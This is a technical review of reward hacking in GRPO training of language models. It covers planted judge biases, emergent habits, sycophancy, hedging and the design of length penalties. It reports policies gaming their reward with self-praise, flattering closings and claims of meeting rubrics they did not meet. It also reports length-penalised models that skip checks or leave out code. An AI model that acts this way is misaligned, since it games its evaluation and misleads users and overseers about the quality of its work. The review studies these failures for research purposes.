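*RLNVR* (2025) describes a GRPO run on social-media posts. After 200 steps, sample posts had gained bold headers, emojis and some repetition. This evidence comes from examples rather than counts, and bold headers and emojis may suit social-media posts. Yin and colleagues trained a chat policy with PPO, and style control barely lowered its Arena-Hard score, so formatting apparently contributed little to that score.

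A rubric, which is a list of criteria written for the prompt, can also explicitly reward formatting. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with such rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

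The policy met 27.6% of the "include this" criteria before training and 42.5% after, while its score on the "avoid this" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three strong AI judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 and conciseness fell by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, that heavy formatting and boilerplate disclaimers are easy ways to earn credit, but they don't claim to have shown that this is the cause.

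### Four biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting one known bias per run. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another checked only whether the answer contained a chosen feature. The training reward was

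$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. Clean scores run from 0 to 1, so the bonus was large. The researchers could then watch the clean score separately. On a sample of answers that two of them graded by hand, it differed from their own scores by 0.095 on average.

They tested four biases:

- **Lexical:** the judge rewarded particular words, such as the "empower" family or a "feel free" closing.
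- **Tone:** it rewarded blessings and polite or reassuring closings.
- **Self-praise:** it rewarded remarks about how well the answer met the request.
- **Format:** it rewarded a rigid three-part structure, for example exactly three section headers. Ordinary numbered lists did not count.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight runs across two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the training reward had pulled ahead of the clean score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

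| Dataset | Planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | None seen | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
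| VerInstruct | Tone | None seen | – | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Within each dataset, hacking started later where the odds ratio was lower. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training incidentally reinforces a feature that tends to appear in good answers and discourages one that tends to appear in bad answers.

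This explanation is reasonable, but there are only six runs and the ratios are noisy. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, the ratio ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 across runs that differed only in the size of the bonus. The ratio also seems to pool answers to different prompts, so it may not hold within a group.

Once hacking had started, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was format on VerInstruct. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern 300 times. It produced the lexical pattern in 100% of trials, the tone pattern in 98.67% and self-praise in 95%, but the format pattern in only 66%. The rigid structure is apparently hard for a small model to write, so the policy had to learn to produce it before it could reliably receive the bonus.

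The hacking lowered scores on IFBench, which tests precise instruction following. The policy trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias scored 33.3, while the policies with lexical and format biases both scored 27.3 and the one with self-praise scored 23.7. On HealthBench, self-praise lowered the score from 47.4 to 36.1. Arena-Hard was a less reliable measure because it depends on a judge. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained one, perhaps because its judge also rewards self-praise.

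These habits are also hard to spot in a single answer, since one polite closing looks normal. An AI monitor that examined samples from 16 checkpoints one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early and late answers found it in all six, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average.

### How common must a habit be before training finds it?

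The two runs without hacking suggest that a bias matters only if the policy already sometimes produces the rewarded pattern. The policy exploited the tone bias by step 68 in replies about someone's health, where a reassuring closing is natural, but never in an instruction-following task, where such a closing is unusual. Wang, Hao and colleagues also think rarity is the reason, and that longer training might eventually uncover both biases.

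GRPO's arithmetic supports this. A group can reinforce a feature only if some of its answers have the feature and others don't. If each of G answers has the feature with probability q, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-(1-q)^G-q^G$$

For groups of eight, this is 57% when q is 10%, 8% when q is 1%, and 0.8% when q is 0.1%. But a rare feature gets a strong push when it does appear. If k answers in a group have it and all are otherwise equally good, each of those k answers has an advantage of

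$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

If only one answer in a group of eight has the rewarded feature, its advantage is 2.65, whatever the size of the bonus. Such a feature can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

The size of the bonus had some effect in the experiments, where answers also differed in quality. When α was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, lexical hacking on HealthBench started at step 70 instead of step 133. The same change moved the start of format hacking on VerInstruct only from step 316 to step 262. At every bonus size, the format feature still took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers.

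Qwen3-4B praised its own answers in 95% of trials when asked to, yet self-praise was the slowest bias to take hold on both datasets. Asking a model to write in a certain style is therefore a poor test of whether it will learn that style in training. Counting how often the model uses the style without being asked would be more useful.

### Habits that nobody planted

A rare habit can still take over, because a training run samples many answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a method closely related to GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The rewards came from two ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, one trained on psychologists' preferences between counselling replies and the other on readers' preferences between short stories.

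In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% in 200 steps. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Each step used 512 answers, so even a habit found in one in a thousand answers would appear about once every two steps.

The reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell. On MindEval, a test of mental-health conversations, the counselling policy peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, with the largest decline in the score for whether replies sound natural and free of templates. The story-writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. These results meet the criteria for stylistic reward hacking better than most chat results do, although the replies also got longer and the benchmarks rely on AI judges too.

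Habits spread even to the reasoning traces, which the reward model never scored. The story prompts came from a Reddit forum, and the share of traces that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. The reasoning receives the same advantage as the answer, so a harmless quirk can spread if it happens to precede high-scoring stories.

Baldo and colleagues then tried penalising each habit as it emerged. Every five steps, a language model searched high-scoring answers for suspicious patterns and wrote a penalty for at most one of them, which a judge applied from then on. The counselling policy trained this way finished at 3.80. Openings with "Okay" spread as before until a penalty was written specifically for them.

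Self-praise also arises without being planted. In a rubric-based run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues cite similar findings by He and colleagues, who saw policies write long evaluations of their own work to influence the judge. He and colleagues proposed adding criteria against this behavior.

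### Flattery and agreement with the user

None of these habits is quite flattery, since a reassuring closing is merely polite and self-praise compliments the model, not the user. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues lists "politeness inflation" and sycophancy alongside verbosity as features that policies exploit, but that listing doesn't establish how often this happens under GRPO.

Evidence that policies learn to agree with the user predates GRPO. A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, cited in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), found that models trained on human feedback shift their stated positions towards what the user seems to believe. The study traced the problem largely to the preference data.

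Mohsin and colleagues used GRPO to reduce sycophancy. They gave a model a question with evidence for one side, then had the user assert an opinion as a student, an expert or a Nobel laureate. In half the cases, the evidence contradicted the user. A good answer follows the evidence and ignores the user's status.

They computed the reward with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the table, E and C are the estimated probabilities of entailment and contradiction, y is the chat model's new answer, b is its earlier answer to the same evidence without pressure, and o is the user's opinion.

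| Reward term | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − C(b, y) | Always |
| Context fidelity | E(b, y) | Always |
| Position consistency | E(b, y) − C(b, y) | When the evidence contradicts the user |
| Agreement penalty, subtracted | 1 for hedging language, plus E(o, y) | Always |
| Factual correctness | E(b, y) | Mathematics and physics only |

The total is a weighted sum, and the factual term has the same formula as context fidelity, so in mathematics and physics it only gives context fidelity more weight. As written, the agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user, which could teach a model to be contrary.

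The researchers first fine-tuned each model on its unpressured answers, then ran GRPO with four answers per prompt. On opinion questions under the strongest pressure, Llama-3.1-8B kept its position 88.7% of the time before training, 74.1% after fine-tuning and 95.2% after GRPO. Some of the paper's other metrics are hard to interpret because it defines two of them in incompatible ways, so tests from outside the project are stronger evidence.

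In SycophancyEval, Sharma and colleagues' earlier benchmark, the user hints at a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B followed the hint 71.5% of the time before training and 55.0% after. Four other models improved by about as much, though all five still followed the hint more than half the time. The benchmark also measures whether a model responds more favorably to work that users present as their own, which is closer to flattery. For Mistral-7B, this gap shrank from 11.4 to 4.7 points.

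GRPO can thus reduce sycophancy when the reward targets it directly. These results don't measure how much a standard chat reward would increase it. Concern about standard chat rewards is based on the older training results and on tests of reward models and AI judges, some of which favoured sycophantic answers.

### Hedging, and a policy that learned to be brief

The same study gives the best evidence on hedging. When the researchers removed the agreement penalty and retrained Llama-3.1-8B, a combined score for hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.287. Before training, the score was 0 on factual questions and 0.07 on opinion questions, so the policy had learned the behaviour. Because the score adds hedging and agreement together, we can't tell how much of the increase was hedging.

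An early version of the training went wrong in a more surprising way. The researchers compared three variants:

- **GRPO v1** had no minimum length. Its reward rose at first, but by step 400 its answers averaged fewer than 60 tokens, often little more than a hedge, and it had drifted far from the reference model.
- **GRPO v2** gave zero reward to any answer under 60 words, which kept length and training stable.
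- **GRPO v3**, the final version, had the steadiest gains in reward and slightly longer answers. Llama-3.1-8B ended up at about 271 tokens per answer.

Mohsin and colleagues explain the collapse by the similar rewards that very short answers all receive, which leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. That explains why a policy would keep giving very short answers, but not why it started. It more likely started because of the pressure-resistance term, which gives a nearly full score to any answer that doesn't contradict the baseline. A single vague sentence is unlikely to contradict it, and each further sentence adds a risk. Mohsin and colleagues also attribute the collapse to too weak a KL penalty, so the minimum length may account for only part of the fix.

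In this case the policy exploited the reward by writing less. A biased reward can make answers longer or shorter depending on which features earn a high score, so a developer who watches only for longer answers would miss a collapse in length like this one.

A learned reward model would probably reduce hedging. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred confident answers, so a chat policy trained on a similar model should learn to sound surer than it is. This prediction comes from tests of reward models, not from counts of hedges during chat training. Rubrics may increase hedging if they award points for disclaimers.

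### Why a length penalty may not help

Most of these habits, including bold text and headers, add very few tokens. Suppose a compliment takes 10 tokens and the reward model adds 0.2 for it. A length penalty removes the incentive only if it exceeds 0.02 per token. At that rate, a useful argument of 200 tokens would lose 4 points.

A milder penalty can even make flattery more attractive. The next example uses invented scores and a penalty of 0.002 per token.

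| Answer | Tokens | Score | Advantage | Score after penalty | Advantage after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100 | 1.0 | −1.39 | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| Short answer with a compliment | 110 | 1.2 | −0.28 | 0.98 | +1.36 |
| Answer with a full argument | 300 | 1.3 | +0.28 | 0.70 | −1.36 |
| Full argument with a compliment | 310 | 1.5 | +1.39 | 0.88 | +0.39 |

Training reinforces both answers that contain the argument when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty makes training suppress the honest argument and reinforce the short flattering answer most. It also raises the combined advantage of the two answers with compliments from 1.11 to 1.75. The penalty cancels most of the credit for the argument, so the compliment accounts for more of the difference between scores, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation magnifies the compliment's effect.

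A length penalty would also reinforce any preference for confident answers, since leaving out caveats makes an answer shorter. At one checkpoint in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers received full rubric credit for 41.2% of prompts. When scores tie, a length penalty alone decides the ranking, so an answer that only claims to have completed a derivation could rank above one that writes it out.

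## What happens when length is penalised inside the reward?

Developers can counter a reward model's preference for long answers by giving longer answers less reward. In the most direct test on chat, such a penalty kept answers to roughly half the length of plain GRPO's, and an AI judge rated them at least as highly. Some cruder penalties suppressed good answers, and others made policies write too little, because GRPO computes advantages from the combined reward, where a length term can easily outweigh small differences in quality.

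### Adding a length term

Most penalties add a term to the reward:

$$\hat R = R+\lambda S$$

R is the original reward, S depends on the answer's length, and λ sets the weight of S. Teams working on mathematics developed the main versions.

*DAPO* (2025), the paper that introduced the DAPO method, uses a fixed limit with a ramp leading up to it:

$$S=\begin{cases}0 & L\le L_{\max}-L_c\\[2pt] \dfrac{L_{\max}-L_c-L}{L_c} & L_{\max}-L_c<L\le L_{\max}\\[2pt] -1 & L>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

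L is the answer's length, L_max is the limit (20,480 tokens in the paper) and L_c is the width of the ramp (4,096). An answer of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing, and one of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer still scores two points more than an equally long wrong one. The ramp replaced a harsher rule that penalised every truncated answer, even if its reasoning was sound. Adding the ramp raised the policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, from 38 to 41.

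A length penalty that ramps up near the token limit would do little about verbosity in chat. The answers that doubled in length in Li and colleagues' chat runs still averaged well below the limit. A developer could set a much lower limit, but it would apply equally to a request for a capital city and a request for a business plan, which need answers of very different lengths.

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, avoid a fixed limit by comparing each answer with the others in its group:

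$$S=\begin{cases}0.5-\dfrac{L-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}} & \text{if the answer is correct}\\[6pt] \min\left(0.5-\dfrac{L-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}},\ 0\right) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the shortest and longest answers are both correct, the shortest gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short but can lose up to 0.5 for being long. The formula measures length only by where an answer falls in the group's range, so a group whose answers run from 300 to 310 tokens gets the same one-point spread as one whose answers run from 300 to 3,000.

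If every answer to a difficult problem is wrong, their rewards differ only because of this length term, so training suppresses the longest attempts. Li and colleagues tried the formula on mathematics and saw training collapse. They blame the length term because it can raise the reward whether or not the answer is right. They left the results out of their comparison, so their account is weak evidence against the original method.

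The third version penalises only correct answers. Arora and Zanette proposed a widely used form:

$$\hat R=\begin{cases}1-\lambda\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{L-\bar L}{\sigma_L}\right) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

L̄ and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and σ(·) is the sigmoid. Wrong answers all receive 0, so a short wrong answer scores no higher than a long one.

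### Choosing the weight

The right λ depends on the scale of the reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reuses DAPO's penalty with rewards of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. This halves the gap between success and failure, so the paper also halves the penalty to keep the two in proportion. A reward model's raw scores have no standard scale, so a λ that suits one reward model may be far too large for another.

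Even with one reward model, the effect of λ changes from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues derive the advantage under an added length term:

$$A=\frac{(R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S)}{\mathrm{std}(R+\lambda S)}$$

μ_R and μ_S are the group's means. The length difference has the same weight λ whether the answer is excellent or useless. When the scores are nearly tied, even a small λ can decide the ranking, as can a length bonus hidden in a reward model.

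Subtracting a length penalty from the reward can also remove length bias completely, at least in principle. If a reward model adds exactly 0.001 to the score for every token, subtracting 0.001 per token leaves only the model's estimate of quality. In practice, a developer doesn't know the size of the bonus, and it may differ between a recipe and a legal question. Padding still raises the reward if the penalty is too small, and a useful explanation can lower it if the penalty is too large.

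### How a correct answer gets a negative advantage

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the Arora–Zanette formula to six answers to a mathematics problem and shows how a length penalty can make GRPO train a model away from a correct solution.

| Length in tokens | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Yes | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | +1.58 |
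| 2,500 | Yes | 1 | +1 | 0.60 | +1.14 |
| 4,000 | Yes | 1 | +1 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| 2,800 | No | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 3,800 | No | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 3,200 | No | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |

The longest correct answer still gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but its reward is now below the group's mean of about 0.25. Its advantage therefore falls from 1 to −0.17, so training makes this correct answer less likely.

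The example uses a much stronger penalty than most developers would. Its rewards correspond to λ = 1, while the same researchers tried values from 0.05 to 0.2 when training models with this formula. At λ = 0.2, the 4,000-token answer would keep an advantage of +0.86. With this spread of lengths, its advantage would become negative only if more than about 93% of the group were correct, for example 15 answers out of 16. Such groups become common as a policy gets better at its training problems.

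If every answer in a group is correct, even the smallest penalty gives some of the longer ones negative advantages. This is the intended effect when the answers are equally good, but it does harm when a longer answer contains something useful that the reward doesn't measure, such as a check that would have caught a mistake.

DRPO avoids sign reversal by normalising correct answers only against one another. A long correct answer then gets a weaker positive signal but never a negative one. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average length from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6%. The Arora–Zanette penalty cut it from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. DRPO also replaces GRPO's objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preventing sign reversals. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods did about equally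 well on a measure that combines accuracy and length (0.297 for DRPO and 0.251 for the penalty), each compared with its own unpenalised version.

### Is the penalty at fault, or the optimiser?

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the form of the penalty matters less than how GRPO handles it. They used about the simplest penalty possible, giving zero reward to any answer over a fixed length. Under GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model became steadily less accurate as its answers shrank. When they divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3% higher than under GRPO, with about the same number of tokens.

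They also found that early in training, all 16 answers to nearly half the prompts received zero reward, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 answers were correct for close to 40% of prompts. These were mostly easy prompts with short answers, and the policy learned to write even less than the limit allowed. They completed their recipe by dropping both kinds of prompt and loosening the upper clip, and they say it cuts length by over 70% without losing accuracy.

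Li and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 49.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 52.4 for the model it started from, while using a quarter as many tokens. On the easier MATH500, it improved slightly, from 92.1 to 93.2. The claim that no accuracy was lost may therefore not hold for the hardest problems.

DRPO and DLER propose different remedies, but both attribute the problem to GRPO's normalisation within the group. Neither paper tests its method on chat. Normalising over the batch should help in chat too, because trivial differences in length would no longer produce full-sized advantages when a group's scores are nearly tied.

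### Why chat needs a different gate

Penalising length only in correct answers requires a reward that identifies which answers are correct. A learned reward model gives each answer a score, such as 1.7 or 3.2, and no score means "correct". If the score is passed through a sigmoid, the reward approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the condition R = 1 would never be met.

The obvious substitute is to penalise length only above a score threshold, but this also causes trouble because a better answer can end up with a lower reward. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and applies only to answers that score above 0.8. An answer that scores 0.79 keeps its reward, while a slightly better one that scores 0.81 falls to 0.71.

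Li and colleagues tried several thresholds in a chat run. Every version performed worse than plain GRPO and ended up with shorter answers than the model usually wrote before training. They attribute this to the jump at the threshold, which is plausible for a strong penalty but less so for a weak one. At the penalty strength they used in their main chat run, the jump would be only about 0.001.

### Multiplying the reward instead

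Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R=R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,L/\bar L}$$

L̄ is the mean length of the whole group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, an answer half the mean length keeps 86% of its reward, one at the mean keeps 75%, and one twice the mean keeps 60%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier method, the powered length penalty, that also multiplies the reward by a length factor.

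GR³ measures length against the group's mean, so a prompt that calls for long answers gets a larger allowance. The Arora–Zanette formula also adapts to the group, but it divides by the spread of lengths, which can be tiny on easy questions. A difference of a few tokens then looks extreme. A comparison after 800 training steps on mathematics shows what can go wrong:

| Method | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
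|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed cut-off at about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Arora–Zanette penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The fixed cut-off hurt accuracy most on hard problems, which need long solutions. The Arora–Zanette penalty barely shortened the solutions to hard problems, but it cut so much from the easier ones that accuracy collapsed. In one example, the policy answered a simple question about rotating a complex number with one garbled line of reasoning and got it wrong.

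### What the algebra promises

Li and colleagues support the method with two propositions. The first is the formula above for an added term, in which length has the same weight for every answer. The second concerns multiplication. If S is now the length factor, an answer's distance from the group's mean reward is

$$RS-\mathbb{E}[RS]=R(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S(R-\mu_R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)$$

In the first term, the effect of the length difference is proportional to the answer's own reward. With α = 0.33, shortening an answer from twice the mean length to the mean adds about 0.13 to the reward of an answer worth 0.9, but only 0.015 to one worth 0.1. A bad answer therefore gains little from being short. When rewards are only 0 or 1, this is equivalent to penalising length only in correct answers.

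The protection is weaker in groups where all the answers are equally bad. If each has a reward of 0.1, the factor of 0.1 cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so length determines the advantages as fully as it would if each reward were 0.9. A verifier avoids this problem because it scores failed answers exactly zero, but a sigmoid reward doesn't because it is always above zero.

GR³ also requires rewards that are never negative. At α = 0.33, two bad answers that each have a raw score of −2, one of average length and one twice as long, would get rewards of about −1.50 and −1.20. The longer answer would rank higher, so the method would encourage padding in bad answers.

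Adding a constant to make all the scores positive isn't enough, because the constant can change which answer wins. Suppose an answer of average length scores 1 and one twice as long scores 2. After rescaling, the longer answer wins, 1.20 to 0.75. Adding ten to both raw scores doesn't change the preference under a Bradley–Terry reward model, but after rescaling the shorter answer wins, 8.27 to 7.23. The reference-based sigmoid reward that Li and colleagues use for chat avoids both problems.

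### Choosing the strength

GR³ comes with a rule for choosing α. Imagine an answer that has the highest reward in its group and exactly the average length. Its advantage shouldn't become negative, which requires

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha}\ \ge\ \mathrm{mean}(\hat R)$$

During a short trial at the start of training, the developer measures how often this condition holds for different values of α, then chooses the largest α for which it holds almost always, for example in at least 99.9% of groups.

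The condition can't hold if all the answers in a group have the top reward but differ in length. For example, if two answers have a reward of 1 and lengths of 0.5 and 1.5 times the mean, their rewards at α = 0.33 become 0.858 and 0.669. These average 0.764, while the imagined answer of average length would get 0.752. Li and colleagues therefore exclude such groups from training.

The rule protects a typical good answer, but an excellent answer that is much longer than average can still get a negative advantage. In chat, that answer may be the one with the most useful detail.

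Li and colleagues also varied α on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At α = 1, the model scored 34.9 on AIME 2024 with 6,316 tokens per answer. At 0.33 it scored 45.2 with 8,381 tokens, and at 0.1 it scored 43.2 with 10,759. Plain GRPO, which has no length penalty, scored 39.6 with 13,054. The strongest penalty therefore lost much of the benefit of training, but the two weaker ones scored higher than no penalty.

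### The chat results

Li and colleagues' chat runs with GR³ used the same two Qwen3 models, reward model and settings as their runs with plain GRPO.

| Policy | Benchmark | Plain GRPO: score | Tokens | GR³: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 85.8 | 2,374 | 85.9 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 33.9 | 1,993 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | 90.6 | 2,343 | 92.8 | 1,178 |
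| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 53.5 | 1,670 | 55.8 | 765 |

After training with GR³, the 8-billion-parameter policy wrote answers about as long as before, while the smaller policy's answers grew by about a fifth. Arena-Hard was scored without style control, so any preference for length in the judge would have helped plain GRPO. That makes it more convincing that GR³'s shorter answers scored as well or better.

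The evidence for multiplying the reward by a penalty, rather than adding one, is less clear. Li and colleagues report that additive penalties quickly shortened answers and badly hurt performance at every weight they tried, but they don't state whether those runs were on mathematics or chat. The main chat results compare GR³ only with plain GRPO, so they show that its penalty is better than none but don't rule out that a well-chosen additive penalty would also work.

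Other evidence from small chat models is of limited help. A length penalty raised the win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 43.8% to 54.9%, but it was applied during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The GRPO run in the same project had no length penalty. The comparison also used single runs judged by a reward model.

### Why can such a weak penalty work?

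The chat runs used α = 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than the 0.33 used for mathematics. At this strength, an answer twice the group's mean length gets only 0.13% less reward than an equally good answer of mean length. At α = 0.33, it would get 20% less.

The likely explanation is that the penalty matters only when rewards are nearly tied. The sigmoid makes near-ties common once a policy's answers score well above the reference, and even a tiny penalty can then change the ranking. This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and the experiments did not test it.

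Suppose one answer has the group's mean length and another is twice as long. The table shows how much higher the longer answer's raw score must be for it to rank first.

| Shorter answer's lead over the reference (raw score) | Its reward before the penalty | Extra raw score the longer answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.77 |
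| 7 | 0.999 | No amount is enough |

Early in training, almost any improvement in an answer justifies doubling its length. Once the shorter answer is about 6.6 points ahead of the reference, no improvement is enough to justify doubling it, because the reward can't rise above 1. This would explain why answers in the GR³ chat run grew at first and then became shorter, although a similar pattern could have other causes.

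The calibration rule also tends to require a small α in chat. In the mathematics runs, each group had 16 answers with rewards of 0 or 1. Once all-correct groups are excluded, any group with a correct answer also has a wrong one. Its mean reward is therefore at least one sixteenth below the maximum, which allows a strong penalty. Chat groups have no minimum gap between mean and maximum reward. If the rule must hold in 99.9% of them, groups with nearly tied answers may require a smaller α.

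If this explanation is right, multiplication may contribute less in chat than the theory suggests. For rewards close to 1, multiplying by the length factor is almost the same as subtracting α times the relative length:

$$\frac{R}{1+\alpha L/\bar L}\approx R-\alpha\,\frac{L}{\bar L}$$

An added penalty with an equally small weight should then behave almost identically in the groups where the penalty matters most. The two versions would still differ in groups that mix good and bad answers, but a 0.13% penalty has almost no effect there. Running both at the same strength on chat prompts would show whether this is right.

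An α of 0.00133 is therefore not a safe default for other chat runs. The same α could act more or less strongly with a reward model on a different scale, a weaker reference answer, or an advantage that isn't divided by the standard deviation.

### Side effects of writing less

A policy that learns to save tokens may also learn to skip necessary work. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a length penalty on correct answers only, then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one mistake. The original model, which checked the text word by word, was right 94% of the time, and the penalised model was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, the penalised model checked the text paragraph by paragraph and missed the mistake. With only 100 attempts per model, the drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

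The same researchers asked the penalised model to reorganise a piece of code and return it in full. It often made the requested change but left out later code that it should have copied unchanged. When they rearranged the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model included that part. It seems to have learned to skip code that needs no changes, which would still annoy a user who asked for a complete file.

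The tone of refusals changed too. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, length-penalised versions of three models refused curtly more often and gave reasons less often, while the overall refusal rate shifted only slightly. A chat model could become less helpful like this without scoring lower on a knowledge test.

As a welcome side effect, the penalised model's reasoning more often acknowledged relying on a planted hint when that hint had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers couldn't explain this improvement, which remained when they compared reasoning of equal length. An earlier study had reported the opposite, but it measured how often the reasoning mentioned a hint, not how often it acknowledged relying on one.

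A comparison on 100 ordinary chat prompts found no clear change in confident errors, confused answers, rude tone or answers that gave too much or too little information. The sample was small and judged by a language model, and all the training was on mathematics, where a verifier confirmed that the shortened answers were still correct. A reward model for chat cannot guarantee this. If it does not lower the score for a missing caveat or step, the length penalty will reward the policy for leaving it out.

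## Does it work better to reward brevity only in good answers?

A length penalty can make a short, poor answer score higher than a longer, better one. To prevent this, some developers give at least part of the reward for brevity only to answers that already score well. In the only direct comparison on chat, one such method cut a policy's output by about a third and kept nearly all the quality that training had added. Two older methods lost between a quarter and a third of that gain. The researchers who ran the comparison also designed the winning method.

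### NVIDIA's Group Relative Length Control

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a 30-billion-parameter open model, introduced Group Relative Length Control (GRLC). The reward in the model's chat training comes from a generative reward model, a large language model that reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The policy writes 16 answers per prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the training program arranges the answers in a circle and compares only neighbours, which takes 16. Each answer's base reward is the average of its scores from the comparisons with its two neighbours.

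With this reward alone, responses grew quickly. NVIDIA distinguishes this from reward hacking because most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the reward model doesn't read. But chat prompts seldom need much reasoning, so the team added a length term. For reasoning of length ℓ_i, it is

$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},\qquad \tilde w_i=w_i-\mathrm{mean}(w)$$

The weight w is 1 for the shortest reasoning in the group and 0 for the longest. A second set of weights, v, does the same for the final answers. If b_i is the base reward, the adjusted reward is

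$$R_i=b_i+0.5\,\tilde w_i+0.5\,\tilde v_i$$

A response that is shortest in both parts therefore gains one point over one that is longest in both. Subtracting the mean of w makes the adjustments average zero, but this doesn't affect the advantages because GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway.

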